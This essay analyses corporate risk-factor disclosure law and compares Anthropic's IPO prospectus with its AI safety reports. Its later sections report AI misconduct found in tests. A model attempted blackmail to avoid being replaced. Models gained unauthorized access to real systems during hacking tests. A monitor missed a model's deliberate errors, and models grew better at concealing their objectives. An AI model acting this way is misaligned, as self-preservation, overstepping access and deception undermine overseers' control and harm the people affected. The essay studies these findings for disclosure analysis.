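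Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a serious misuse of data and a 30 percent chance that such misuse would badly hurt the company. She puts the chance of harm at 3 percent, but if the misuse has already happened, the right figure is 30 percent. So even if Facebook's sentence is only about harm, an investor who doesn't know about the misuse will greatly underestimate the risk. This is a good reason to want the misuse disclosed. But Bumatay could reply that the investor's mistake comes from Facebook's silence rather than from the sentence, and securities law does not generally punish silence.

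The judges also disagreed about what investors already knew. The Guardian had reported the harvesting in December 2015, which Bumatay considered enough to make much of the scandal public. The majority noted that Facebook had responded by promising to investigate and had not confirmed any wrongdoing before it filed the report. This applies the "total mix" test from *TSC*, since a newspaper's allegation that the company has not confirmed adds less to what investors know than an admission would.

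Alphabet had already asked the Supreme Court to adopt the forward-looking view. The company argued that a risk "captures what might occur, not what has occurred", and that federal appeals courts disagreed on the point (Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation, 2022). The Court declined to hear the case.

Facebook asked the Supreme Court a narrower question, whether a warning is misleading when it omits a past event that "presents no known risk of ongoing or future business harm" (quoted in The D&O Diary's *U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Facebook Case Saying Writ Improvidently Granted*, 2024). At the argument in November 2024, some justices seemed skeptical of Facebook's position. Sixteen days later, the Court dismissed the case in a single sentence without giving a reason (*Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2024). The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but it does not bind courts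 in the rest of the country.

The Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief supporting Facebook, and its *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) warns that the ruling will make companies disclose immaterial past incidents, leaving investors with more text to search for the facts that matter to them. Large technology companies deal with many minor abuses of their systems, and a full list would help nobody. The requirement that an omission be material should exclude most of these incidents. But a lawyer who is unsure whether a court would consider an incident material has reason to include it to avoid liability.

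### Where other courts draw the line

The exercise-bike maker Peloton warned investors that if it misjudged demand, it could end up with too much inventory and have to sell it at a discount. In 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found no fault with this warning in Peloton's May 2021 filing but held that it was potentially misleading in the August and November filings, according to Mondaq's *Potential Liability for Failure to Update Hypothetical Risk Factor Disclosure*. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Partially Revives Putative Securities Fraud Class Action Against Fitness Company* reports that former employees alleged unsold equipment was building up at ports by August.

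A warning can therefore become misleading even if nobody edits it. The furniture maker's lawyer did not consider this when she left the earthquake warning in. That possibility gives companies a reason to reread their risk factors each quarter, though not to delete any.

In May 2026, the same court dismissed a similar suit against Gap, which had overestimated demand for a line of plus-size clothes and had to sell the surplus at a steep discount. The shareholders argued that investors should be able to sue over a warning whenever the company fails to disclose that the risk has already come true in some way. The court rejected this rule and said that whether a warning is actionable "depends on context", the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports. The National Law Review's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Complaint Challenging Company's Risk Disclosures* (2026) interprets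 the decision as protecting generic warnings unless the company told investors that the risk was merely hypothetical.

If that reading is right, the decision favors vague text. A company that writes "we may misjudge demand" is fairly safe. One that adds "but we have not done so this year" tells investors much more, but takes on a legal risk each time it repeats the sentence.

Companies have less legal protection when they first sell shares. Investors in the health insurer Bright Health alleged that its 2021 prospectus presented some existing problems, including a backlog of unprocessed claims, as mere possibilities. The Second Circuit (2025) revived their suit. The legal publisher Casemine explains that investors who sue over a prospectus under the Securities Act can rely on negligence and don't have to allege intent to deceive. So, other things being equal, a reader has somewhat more reason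 to trust the risk factors in a Form S-1 than those in a Form 10-K.

The SEC can also bring its own cases. *Securities Litigation* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, suggests that under Paul Atkins the agency may bring fewer cases over hypothetical risk factors, but says the Peloton ruling is likely to encourage private plaintiffs.

But private suits are slow. Nine years after the filing in dispute, Facebook's case was back in the trial court, where the judge was still deciding which claims could continue (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, N.D. Cal. 2026). He let the risk factor claim proceed based on Cambridge Analytica's original misuse of the data, but not on the firm's later misuse, because the shareholders had not properly pursued that theory on appeal.

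Facebook had argued that it would make no sense to deceive the public through "risk factors buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The judge answered that the purpose of these filings is to inform the market. The defense failed, but in making it the company came close to saying what critics of risk factors have long claimed. At an earlier hearing, an appeals judge had called the company's disclosures "so general" that they were "just not very helpful" (Dorothy Atkins, 2023, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt Meta's 'Boilerplate' Risk Disclosures*).

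Liability can also produce new boilerplate. A week after the Alphabet decision, lawyers recommended in Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* that companies add a disclaimer saying that listed risks may already have occurred. They also advised companies not to call their risks materially unchanged when one of them has come true. That advice makes filings more accurate, but the disclaimer makes them less useful, because a company can publish the same page whether or not it has had a breach.

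### Who checks a risk section

A company's auditor has to read the risk section and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements. The auditor also has to raise any material misstatement of fact they notice, but auditing standards don't require them to search for evidence. For example, the auditor should object if the company wrote that it had no debt due next year and its accounts showed $200 million due, but has no duty to find out whether intruders have been in the billing system.

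The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires SEC staff to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. They generally comment on a prospectus before the company sells its shares, but they review an annual report only after investors have received it. The staff send the company questions, the company replies or revises its text, and the SEC later publishes the letters. This process can expose a warning that is vague or that conflicts with the company's press releases, but it is unlikely to turn up an internal memo like Google's.

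An SEC comment letter can influence companies that never received it. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (2018), Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Tucker studied year-to-year changes in the risk factors of companies that had received no letter. These companies revised their text more if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry's leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry.

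The SEC may be able to improve many filings with a few well-chosen comment letters, but larger revisions are not necessarily more truthful. Cazier and colleagues found that SEC staff object less to an industry's standard wording, so companies that copy a rival's corrected paragraph may satisfy the staff without examining their own risks.

### California's ban on misleading statements about AI risk

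An investor can sue over a misleading risk factor, but a member of the public endangered by an AI model usually has no similar claim over a misleading system card. California partly filled this gap in 2025 with SB 53. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the law bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law also bars large developers from making misleading statements about whether they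 comply with their own safety frameworks.

Neither ban applies to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tests a model carefully, reports that the risk is low and turns out to be wrong should be protected. The exception makes sense, because nobody can be certain about such risks, and developers would publish very little if every mistake were illegal. But it also means that the state must show that the developer lacked good faith or a reasonable basis, not just that the statement was wrong, and most of the evidence will be inside the company.

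The Facebook ruling suggests how the ban might apply to hypothetical wording. OpenAI disclosed that a monitor had missed most of Astra's deliberate errors in one test. If it had written only that future models "may" become harder to monitor, California's Attorney General could have argued that this presented a known result as a possibility. A court would not have to accept the comparison with the Facebook case, because the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a different law.

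The penalties under California's SB 53 are small for companies of this size. A company can be fined at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law's whistleblower protections may matter more. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, certain employees can report violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority, which makes it more likely that someone outside the company will learn of a false statement.

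California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments for new models, so they can't completely avoid talking about catastrophic risk. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that companies now have a reason to avoid the subject. This objection is more convincing for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. In the required documents, a cautious developer is more likely to write vaguely than to write nothing.

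An early dispute shows that a vague safety framework can give a developer a defense that a precise one would not. In February 2026, Fortune reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

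### What an auditor of an AI company would need to see

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing AI developers somewhat as accountants audit companies' finances. An auditor would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole organization, because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it, and because a good test result gives little assurance if an outsider can steal the model.

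They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more access to private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
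| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, taking still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access as the level of assurance rises. Depending on the audit, they could see a model's internal workings, records of its training, how the company divides its computing power, and the minutes of safety decisions, and they could interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read particularly sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full audit report, while the public would get a summary or an edited version.

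An auditor working below the highest level could miss a serious deception, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the highest level, so readers currently have to trust developers not to deceive them. Auditing is difficult partly because developers constantly change their systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A financial audit of last year's accounts does not go out of date in this way, because the sales it covers have already happened.

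Some of the many co-authors work at organizations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo, and would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. This is a reason to examine the case for audits closely, although these testers know better than most people what developers have refused to show them.

### What outside reviewers have been able to do

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed developers' reasoning as well as their models. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot risk report on whether its models might sabotage people's work or decisions, along with METR's review of the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Such a review is more useful than a simple endorsement because readers learn which parts of the argument an expert found weak.

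METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how much a reviewer can depend on the developer. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about things METR could not observe, such as how OpenAI had trained the model. METR relied partly on those answers to conclude that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR had considered. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. Readers therefore could not rule out that OpenAI had removed something, though the approval requirement does not show that it did.

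Time also limits outside review, as it did when Apollo had three days with Astra. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their assessments, but a developer could comply by reporting that an evaluator had a few days.

Embedding evaluators inside a company could ease this problem. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works there all year could see a model during training, watch staff respond to alarms and notice when managers drop a test.

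How much readers gain from the pledges will depend on the terms. An embedded evaluator who needs permission to publish may learn a great deal but be able to tell the public little. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are judging may also become reluctant to criticize them. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards for auditors that would help here too: disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between a developer and its auditor, and standard contracts that stop a company from shopping for a lenient reviewer. They also want an independent body to inspect the auditors, as one does in accounting.

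### When honesty is the cheaper choice

Liability and outside review affect a company's decision to be honest. Suppose a company has a serious weakness, and admitting it would lower the company's market value by $60 million. If the company hides the weakness, there is a 40 percent chance that the truth comes out anyway, in which case shareholders lose the $60 million plus any penalty. An outside reviewer would raise the chance of discovery to 80 percent.

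| Situation | Chance the truth comes out | Average loss if it does | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40% | $60 million | $24 million |
| $1 million fine | 40% | $61 million | $24.4 million |
| $1 million fine, outside reviewer | 80% | $61 million | $48.8 million |
| $100 million settlement | 40% | $160 million | $64 million |
| $100 million settlement, but a disclaimer halves the chance of paying it | 40% | $110 million | $44 million |
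| The same settlement and disclaimer, outside reviewer | 80% | $110 million | $88 million |

In this example, disclosing the weakness is cheaper for the company only when hiding it would cost more than $60 million. A large settlement is enough to make disclosure cheaper, unless the company has a disclaimer that often defeats the suit. Adding an outside reviewer makes disclosure cheaper again, because the company is much more likely to be caught. If the penalty is a fine as small as California's, hiding the weakness is still cheaper, even with a good reviewer.

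The table leaves out the trust a company loses when people discover a cover-up. When the Google+ bug became public, the financial press criticized Google's silence as well as its security. If this loss of trust cost a company another $50 million, and the fine were $1 million, the expected cost of hiding the weakness would be about $89 million with a reviewer and $44 million without one. AI developers depend heavily on the trust of governments and large customers, so the chance of discovery may matter more to them than the size of the fine.

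Liability and review also distort documents in different ways. Fear of lawsuits encourages vague wording. A reviewer can ask what a vague sentence means and see the evidence behind it, but may soften its conclusions to keep the company's cooperation. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

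Independent review could also make the law easier to enforce. If a reviewer tells a developer in writing that a statement about its model is wrong, and the statement is published unchanged, the developer will have trouble claiming it acted in good faith. Shareholders used an SEC comment letter against Credit Suisse in much the same way.

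## One company's risks in a prospectus and in safety reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes many of the same dangers in its prospectus and its safety documents, but it can face much greater legal liability for misleading investors than for misleading the public. Comparing the documents is therefore a fair test of whether legal pressure makes a company's account of its risks more informative.

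Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1 on June 1, 2026, and revised it five times before publishing the form on October 26, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. A week later it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its offering of about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and that trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering.

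### The length of the list

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in the October filing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, which makes rockets and AI models and went public in June. A draft that the press described in September had 80 pages of risk factors out of 261, so the section grew by October, but its share of the document fell slightly, from 31 to 28 percent.

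In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) puts the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus at about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Reading Anthropic's section at 240 words a minute would take almost five hours.

Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies preparing to sell shares commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Quantinuum's risk section is evidence of this, since it is more than two-thirds as long as Anthropic's even though quantum computers raise few of the fears that AI does.

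Anthropic's risk section is also long partly for ordinary reasons. The safe harbor doesn't cover an initial public offering, which gives the company more reason to warn at length. The company also has very large contracts to explain, and it includes a group of risk factors headed "Risks Related to our Governance Structure". The page count is therefore poor evidence of whether the company considers itself unusually dangerous, and its statements about particular dangers are better evidence.

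### Models that act against instructions

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Any AI developer could give that warning, but according to Mills, Anthropic also discloses that AI models, including its own, have already shown behavior resembling blackmail, and that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests.

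In one of these incidents, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

The rulings against Alphabet and Facebook give companies a reason to state such incidents as facts, and a competitor couldn't copy the passage. But much of it was already public, so investors who had followed the news would have learned less from the prospectus than others. In July, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems.

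Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is much more informative about blackmail. It describes a test in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values.

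Anthropic designed the test to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so 84 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use. A reader told only that Claude had shown behavior resembling blackmail might imagine a threat to a real customer. The card gives both the rate and the circumstances, which readers need to judge how alarming the behavior is.

Risk reports also include an overall rating. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic reportedly raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The passages that Nolan, Mills and CBS News quote from the prospectus contain no comparable rating and no probability.

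Readers can tell from a change in rating whether the company thinks the risk has risen or fallen, but not by how much. A change from "very low" to "low" is a hundredfold increase if the ratings mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, but only a doubling if they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500.

Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. This doesn't necessarily contradict a rating of "low" in a risk report, because the report covers Anthropic's own models, while his estimate covers every developer's AI, including models that nobody has built yet. But a reader would be mistaken to take "low" as Anthropic's opinion of AI in general.

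Nolan also reports that Anthropic admits its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. The company writes that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It presents this decline only as a possibility, but if the models are already better at concealment, an investor would want to know whether the measurements have already become less reliable. OpenAI answered a similar question about Astra by publishing its monitor's catch rate.

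### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic uses Claude to help build later versions of Claude. It warns investors that misaligned behavior in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Inherited flaws, it says, could be "difficult to detect or remediate" (quoted by CBS News). It also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and make them safe.

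In the risk factor that Nolan quotes, Anthropic writes that its models produce "a large and growing share" of its code. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, had given a more exact figure, saying that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though its own models made the ratings.

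Someone who read only "large and growing" might have guessed 30 percent or 90 percent, and would not have known how quickly Claude's part in the research had grown. Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's figures, but they can compare them with the next ones it publishes.

Anthropic's November 2 amendment to its October filing added a sentence about this risk, which Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo explains that meeting this definition could trigger extra safety rules.

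Anthropic added the sentence within a week of the first public version, so someone had decided that investors needed it. The sentence refers to a threshold that the company wrote itself, and a competitor couldn't truthfully copy the sentence without similar evidence. It should also change the estimate of a reader who thought the threshold was years away.

But "may imminently" in that sentence is consistent with crossing the threshold next month or never, and readers can't see the company's internal estimates. An investor also has to read the Responsible Scaling Policy to learn what the definition covers and how the company has promised to respond.

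Securities law could make the sentence more useful over time. If Anthropic crosses the threshold it defined and a later report still says it "may" do so, shareholders could argue, as Peloton's did, that the unchanged warning had become misleading. This gives the company a legal reason to tell investors when it crosses the threshold, in addition to anything it has promised in its framework.

It is not clear why Anthropic added the sentence when it did. Rijo thinks the amendment was meant to update the financial statements. National Law Review notes that companies often revise their disclosures in response to SEC comments, but some changes reflect new developments. Once the SEC publishes its letters, they should show whether its staff asked about this risk.

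The prospectus also explains better than a safety framework why a company might accept the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that having AI improve AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Mills reports that Anthropic acknowledges its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safeguards. Investors can see from this that moving slowly would also be a business risk, which helps them judge how long the company's caution might last.

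### Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's prospectus includes an example of its own product being misused for hacking. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its programming tool, Claude Code. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the group tried to break into roughly 30 targets around the world and succeeded in a limited number of cases.

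Anthropic's account of the attack, published in November 2025, is more useful for judging the danger. The company estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, which is why the attackers still couldn't leave it entirely unsupervised.

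Anthropic is fairly frank in the prospectus about how its safeguards against misuse can fail. It writes that people may get around its automated filters, that the filters may become outdated, and that someone may disable them by accident. It also discloses that it verifies customers differently depending on how they access its models. This last disclosure is the most useful because it gives a regulator or a large customer a specific question to ask.

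The quoted text on biological weapons is more general. Nolan reproduces Anthropic's statement that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm" than past cyberattacks. The company has no comparable attack to describe, but for the Claude Opus 4 card it tested how well people could draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63 percent on average, and those without it scored 25 percent. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, and applied them.

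The trial measured how much difference a model made to someone's planning, which a reader can't learn from a statement that biology could be worse than hacking. The result is limited because Opus 4 is now an old model and someone with a written plan would still have much to do before having a weapon.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of harm to society as well as to its own business, so the prospectus and the safety reports partly overlap on who would be harmed. Its warnings often end with the standard phrase "could adversely affect our business". Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic using the phrase even about an accident caused by another developer's AI, which could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. But Anthropic also writes that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that would "harm society", and the passage Nolan quotes does not present this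 as a loss for shareholders.

Anthropic's legal form may partly explain this. It is a public benefit corporation, and in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so victims would bear much of the uninsured loss.

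### Numbers for money and words for danger

Anthropic is far more exact in its filings about its bills than in the quoted warnings about its models.

| Subject | How Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|
| Purchase commitments and leases | About $895.4 billion |
| The part of these owed for Google's cloud | About $121.3 billion |
| Possible further payments under agreements without fixed amounts | $150 billion to $175 billion |
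| Code written by its own models | "A large and growing share" |
| Its ability to measure whether models are aligned | "May decline" |
| Progress toward its own threshold for accelerated research | "May imminently meet" it |

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a contract with Google states what Anthropic owes, while nobody can look up the probability that a model will sabotage its developer. However, the third row shows that the company will publish a range when it is unsure of an amount. It could also have replaced "a large and growing share" with a percentage it had already published.

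Hope and colleagues found that investors respond mainly to sums of money and dates. On that evidence, the passages about computing contracts are likely to affect Anthropic's share price more than those about misaligned models, regardless of which danger is greater.

### How commentators read the filing

Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning", but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

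Mills and Mowshowitz disagree largely because they compare the filing with different things. Mills compares it with other companies' prospectuses, and no company in modern times had gone to such extremes in one. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic for years, compares it with what the company's staff say elsewhere. A warning that AI could pose existential risks is mild next to Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent, or next to his warning in September, reported by Boston 25 News, that within a year an AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet.

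The complaint about the passive voice concerns substance as well as style. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports the central warning that AI could be catastrophic if it is misused, weaponized or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy. The wording leaves out who would allow AI that autonomy, and Anthropic is one of the companies that would.

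Mowshowitz also describes documents of this kind as mostly repetitive boilerplate, but adds that "the parts that count still count". The comparison supports both points. The break-ins, the Chinese hacking campaign and the sentence added in November are specific to Anthropic, but they could fit on a few of the 93 pages. An investor with five hours would learn more about the models by reading those few pages and a recent system card than by reading all 93.

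David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. He called this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". In his view, who can act on Anthropic's warnings matters more than how the company words them.

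Public shareholders who find the risk section alarming can sell their shares, but they mostly can't make the company slow down. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

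The safety documents have the same limitation. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic says that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee they will be right. A system card gives the public more of the evidence behind such a call than the prospectus does, but the same small group of people makes the call. This strongly supports Hsu's reading.

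Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offering price, but the share price isn't enough to determine which reading is right. Investors may have dismissed the warnings, or they may have taken them seriously and expected profits large enough to compensate. They may also have known most of the facts already.

Market prices provide almost no evidence of how investors judge the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. So will every other company's shares, so an investor who fears extinction gains no protection by avoiding Anthropic. Studies of debt insurance, by contrast, could use prices to test what investors had learned, because the seller of the insurance expected to still exist when payment was due.

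On the first day of trading, Amodei wrote in a message that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This was a stronger promise than Mowshowitz had understood from the prospectus, which was that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause alone in February.

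These positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic will hold back a model it considers unsafe, however fast its competitors move. But in the remarks the newspaper quotes, he didn't name any test result that would cause a delay, and the investors who bought at $83 had agreed to the price before he made the promise.

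## Rules that could make the documents more informative

Anthropic wrote its 93 pages of risk factors under a rule that already discourages generic warnings, and it left out percentages it had published elsewhere. A better rule would have to change companies' incentives to write this way. Regulators can make it safer for companies to leave text out, or tell them exactly what to include, and can give outsiders a way to check the result.

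### A summary for long risk sections

In 2020, the SEC changed Item 105 to require a summary for risk sections over 15 pages and a separate place for generic risks. It hoped these changes would make risk sections shorter and less generic.

Deloitte and the University of Southern California found that S&P 500 companies' risk sections grew anyway, from an average of just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) reports that the average number of risk factors also kept rising and reached nearly 32 in 2023.

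These figures don't prove that the rule had no effect, because companies also had to describe risks from a pandemic, high inflation and several wars. But the rule gave them only a weak incentive to cut. A company with 20 pages of risk factors could comply by adding a two-page summary. To avoid the summary, it would have had to delete five pages that its lawyers might need.

The rule on generic risks depends on companies to label their own text. Allen Huang, who commented on the SEC's proposal, warned that companies might label most or all of their risks as specific. A company gains nothing in court by having labeled one of its own warnings generic.

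### Making generic warnings unnecessary

Atkins, who thinks companies write long lists of risks largely for their lawyers, offered two other ideas in February 2026. One is that the SEC or the company itself could publish, outside the annual report, a list of risks that apply to most companies in most industries, such as new legislation, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. The company would then refer to that list in its annual report and add only the risks particular to it. The furniture maker could drop its general paragraph about earthquakes and still warn that its only varnish supplier has a factory on a fault line.

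Investors told the SEC that a shared list of general risks could remove too much information from filings. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how each one is exposed and what it plans to do. The California pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that boilerplate doesn't help investors, but opposed a general list that would replace company-specific text. In early 2020, an airline and a maker of video-call software could both have pointed to the same entry on pandemics, although their exposure was very different. A shared list would be harmless only if companies still had to explain any unusual exposure.

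Atkins also suggested a safe harbor under which a company's failure to disclose the effects of publicized events "reasonably likely to affect most companies" would not count as a material omission. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out that courts could disagree about what this phrase covers.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group whose members come from finance, business, law and universities, drafted different wording. It would protect a company that omits a risk if the company reasonably expects no "materially disproportionate effect" on itself relative to "similarly situated companies". This is better in that it depends on the company's own exposure. But if "similarly situated" means other airlines when the company is an airline, it could omit the risk of a pandemic that would ground them all. Comparing the company with listed companies in general would avoid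 this.

Neither version addresses the other legal use of a warning, which is to protect a company's forecasts. The furniture maker's lawyer added the earthquake paragraph for that purpose, so forgiving its omission would give her little reason to delete it unless the rule also protected forecasts made without it. John Jenkins adds in *Disclosure Reform* (2026) that the SEC can shield companies only from claims under the securities laws, and that they may face other kinds.

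Many investors oppose any new safe harbor. The New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability", and the Alphabet and Facebook rulings support this because they gave companies a reason to state past incidents as facts. Nasdaq wants the SEC to declare that risk factors are purely forward-looking, which could remove that reason. A safe harbor for common events would do less harm, because investors usually know about those events already. Some opponents would rather have SEC staff challenge generic text more often, according to Goodwin's *Revisiting Regulation S-K* (2026). The staff would first have to accept less of each industry's standard wording.

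The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, doubts that the SEC should try to cut the volume of disclosure at all. Its letter quotes a February hearing at which Representative Bill Foster told Atkins that AI could find a crucial footnote in a stack of paper no person would read. Atkins called this a good point but asked whether the disclosures were worth the cost of the lawyers who prepare them. If investors read with AI, deleting generic warnings would mainly save companies money, and readers would learn more only if companies replaced the warnings with specific information.

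The SEC planned to propose broader disclosure changes in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). But on November 23, A&O Shearman wrote that the review of Regulation S-K was still under way and that the SEC had yet to propose meaningful litigation reform. Atkins's safe harbor was therefore still only an idea. A&O Shearman also cautions that his reforms may not outlast the current administration.

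### Ranked risks in the European Union

The EU regulates the content of risk factors more directly. Its 2017 Prospectus Regulation limits the risks in a prospectus to those that are specific to the company or its securities and material to an investor's decision. The company has to judge each risk by its probability and the size of the possible harm, and it may publish the result as low, medium or high. It sorts the risks into a few categories and, under the original text, had to put the most material first in each.

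A national regulator must approve the prospectus before the company can use it. SEC staff also review a Form S-1 before a company sells shares, but Item 105 only discourages companies from listing generic risks, so the staff have no ban to enforce.

The EU changed these rules in its Listing Act of 2024, which aimed to make selling shares to the public cheaper. The Act expressly bans risk factors that are generic, that serve only as disclaimers, or that don't give investors a clear enough picture of the specific risk. Lawmakers probably added this ban because the earlier rule had not kept such text out. A company also no longer has to put the most material risks first, but it must list them in a way consistent with its own assessment.

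The main objection to requiring companies to rank their risks is that they could be sued over the order. Chin and colleagues found that the order of risks in US filings helps predict credit and goodwill losses, but US companies choose that order freely. If the order became a legal statement, lawyers might start choosing it and make it less revealing. A narrower rule could require a company to name its three most serious risks and explain the choice, without ranking the other 29.

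### The SEC's cybersecurity rule

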